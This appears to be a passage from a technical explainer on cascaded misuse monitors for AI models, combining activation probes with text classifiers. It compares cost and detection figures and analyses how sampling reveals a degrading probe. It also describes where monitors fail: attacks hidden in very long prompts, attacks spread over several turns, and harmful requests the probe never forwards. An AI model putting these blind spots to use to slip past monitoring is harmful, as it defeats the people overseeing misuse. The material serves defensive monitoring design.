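Anthropic's cascade forwards every exchange with a probe score above a threshold to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is the weighted sum of log-odds described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues compare this design with two earlier ones. Compute use is given relative to the previous generation of classifiers, which is set at 100.

| | Share forwarded | Computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
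|---|---|---|---|
| One text classifier reads everything | – | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe saves so much compute because the small text classifier used about 77% of the middle design's total. The larger classifier used the remaining 6.4 units to read 10% of traffic. In the final system it reads 5.5%, which takes about 3.5 units, the system's entire compute use. Staging accounts for only part of the 43-fold reduction from 150 units, because a more efficient version of the large classifier had already cut compute threefold.

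The trial scored real traffic without blocking anything. The final system would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe forwarded. Some of the exchanges it would have refused may have been harmful, so its false-alarm rate on all traffic was at most 0.05%.

People trying to defeat the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the middle design. This is the lowest rate of any of the designs, but there are too few cases to show an improvement. At the middle design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or no serious weaknesses almost half the time.

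*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests that score below a lower threshold pass, those that score above an upper threshold raise an alarm, and a language model decides the rest. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can raise an alarm without a second check.

Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. The error was 2.64% for the probe they selected and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash run on every request. Combining the two, with about 8% of requests sent to Flash, gave a lower error than either alone. One version of this cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Their findings informed the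 probes Google now uses in Gemini.

The model itself can serve as the first monitor instead of a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. With Claude Fable 5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. They also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Unlike a probe's score, each assessment includes a sentence explaining it, which would help a human reviewer. But if the stronger classifier read only the conversations flagged by self-assessment, it would miss 22% of those it would otherwise have flagged.

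Each added stage is another chance to drop a harmful case. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that the company's internal traffic goes through before a human responds: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If a system had four layers that each passed on 95% of the harmful cases they received, and no case could skip a layer, 81% of harmful cases would reach a person.

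### When the prompts get longer

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts that were mostly ordinary code. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
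|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging fails because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the rest each score −1. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.999 in one of 900,000. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

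Taking a maximum also gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. Another redesigned probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. In a cascade, that probe would send most long prompts to the text monitor, which would eliminate much of the saving.

The attention probe would fail less visibly. It looked competitive on short attacks and raised no false alarms on long prompts, but it missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. Any of those attacks that scored below the lower threshold would never reach Flash, which missed only 6% when it read everything. Flash Lite would be a poor second monitor here because it also did worse on long attacks, missing more than half.

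The selected probe solved the length problem but still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, even though its training data included such conversations.

### When the probe is the better monitor

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) reports a case where the text monitor wasn't more accurate, though designers of cascades usually assume it is. Reflection AI trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled segments of agents' work. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score can reflect earlier steps.

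The researchers calibrated the monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In the test, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, slightly above the intended limit. Requiring Kimi K3 to confirm every alarm in a cascade at this threshold would reduce detection to at most 72.7%.

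The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on data and labels of the same kind as the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. A language model produced the labels by answering a long series of questions about each segment, so a text monitor given as much computing time as that model might do much better than the single call tested here.

The text monitors did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At the stricter of two calibrated settings, Kimi K3 detected 57.6% of harmful requests and flagged 0.13% of harmless ones. The probe detected 67.6% but flagged 2.00% of harmless requests, about 15 times as many. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions rather than each step. A designer could therefore reasonably let the probe decide alone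 on long agent sessions and forward isolated requests to a text monitor.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on every token lowered the model's output by 4.8% when the two shared a graphics processor, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

### The probe limits what the system can catch

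Suppose the probe forwards 90 of 100 harmful requests and the text monitor catches 95% of those. The cascade catches 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the probe forwards only 50 because the requests are of an unfamiliar kind, the cascade catches 47.5. A perfect text monitor would raise this only to 50, because the other 50 requests never reach it.

The loss can be larger when the final score includes the probe's score, as it does in Anthropic's system. A harmful exchange could then reach the text classifier and still be missed. If its log-odds were −3 from the probe and 3 from the classifier, the final score would be −0.3, just below an alarm threshold of 0.

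### What a random sample adds

A designer can send a random sample of the remaining requests straight to the text monitor and judge them by its score alone. If the probe forwards a share $d$ of harmful requests, the text monitor catches a share $e$ of those it reads, and the sample contains a share $r$ of the requests not forwarded, the system catches

$$e\,\big(d + r(1-d)\big)$$

Suppose there are 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe also forwards 5% of the harmless ones. With $e = 0.95$, the numbers caught per day are as follows.

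| Share of remaining requests sampled | Caught if the probe forwards 90 | Caught if it forwards 50 | Extra requests to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 85.6 | 48.0 | about 950 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 52.3 | about 9,500 |
| All | 95.0 | 95.0 | about 94,900 |

Sampling is an inefficient way to catch more harmful requests. A 1% sample adds about a fifth to the text monitor's workload but catches at most one extra harmful request every two days.

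The 1% sample is mainly useful for showing when the probe gets worse. Over 30 days, it should turn up about 3 harmful requests if the probe forwards 90 in 100 harmful requests, and about 14 if it forwards 50. If the operator investigates whenever a month's sample contains 8 or more, it will investigate needlessly in about 1% of months while the probe forwards 90 in 100, and will investigate in about 97% of months if the probe forwards only 50. A 5% sample would provide the same evidence in six days.

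A person has to check the alarms from the sample, because even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the text monitor will wrongly flag about 28 harmless requests in the month's sample. That is enough to obscure a rise in true alarms from 3 to 14. Checking about 40 alarms a month is easy, and the confirmed cases provide training examples of what the probe misses.

The sample can also measure the decline. In the month with the weaker probe, the text monitor catches about 1,425 harmful requests among those forwarded. Scaling up the 14 or so it catches in the 1% sample gives roughly another 1,425 among those not forwarded, so the probe is forwarding about half of the harmful requests. The text monitor's detection rate cancels out of this estimate if it is the same in both groups. If the requests the probe misses are also harder for the text monitor to catch, the true decline is larger than the estimate.

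Testing with known harmful examples is quicker, but it only covers kinds of harm the designer has already thought of. A random sample can reveal new kinds if the text monitor or the person checking recognizes them.

### How a mixture would respond

A mixture would run the text monitor on all 100,000 requests, about 20 times as many as the cascade forwards, so it would have a text score even for harmful requests that the probe misses. A gate that favours the probe can still stop the system from flagging those requests. But once the operator discovers the fault, they can drop the probe and reapply the threshold using the saved text scores, whereas the operator of a cascade would first have to run the text monitor on the old traffic.

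The operator of a mixture would probably notice this decline sooner as well. In the cascade, the number of forwarded requests falls from about 5,085 to 5,045 a day, which is less than the random variation of about 70. In the mixture, the operator can count the requests that the text monitor flags but the probe scores as harmless. At a text false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that count rises from about 104 to 142 a day, with random variation of about 10, so the change would be visible within a day or two.

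The cascade makes the opposite fault, a probe that forwards too much, easier to notice. If a model update makes the probe forward 60% of requests instead of 5%, the text monitor's workload grows twelvefold, and the operator sees higher costs and longer delays almost immediately. In a mixture, the amount of computing stays the same and the fault appears as extra false alarms. The cascade's detection doesn't suffer if the text monitor decides alone and can keep up, but many operators cap spending on it. If the cap covers 10% of traffic and the text monitor reads a random sample of the forwarded requests, it reads only a sixth of them. Even if the probe forwarded all 100 harmful requests, the system would then catch only about 16.
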